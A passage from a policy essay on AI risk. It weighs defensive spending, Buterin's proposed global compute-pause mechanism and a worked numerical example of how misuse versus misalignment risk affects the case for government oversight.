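Safety advocates mostly support this spending because it reduces some of the dangers they worry about without weakening their other proposals. For example, the Nuclear Threat Initiative asked the Trump administration to promote DNA screening and to lead international work on AI safety. Anthropic has paid for more defensive work than most companies, yet in late November it delayed its newest model by six weeks to improve its safeguards and urged the federal government to bring about pauses in AI training, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

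Buterin doesn't think defence is enough either. If superintelligence may be only a few years away, he thinks people also need a way to slow the most dangerous work. He would start with liability. If that proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 per cent or more for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies renewed their permission every week. This is a much greater power than most licensing bills would create, although Buterin designed it so that no single body could use it to favour one developer.

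How much defensive spending weakens the case for oversight depends on how much of the risk comes from misuse and how much from misalignment. Suppose the total risk is 10 per cent, with six points from misuse and four from misalignment. If the spending halves the misuse risk and cuts the misalignment risk by a tenth, 6.6 per cent remains. Oversight that removes two fifths of the remaining risk would have removed 4 points before the spending but removes about 2.6 after it. If the drawbacks of oversight are as bad as 3 points of risk, it was worth having before the spending but not after. But if misalignment accounts for nine of the original ten points, 8.6 per cent remains after the same spending, and oversight removes about 3.4 points, so it is still worth having.
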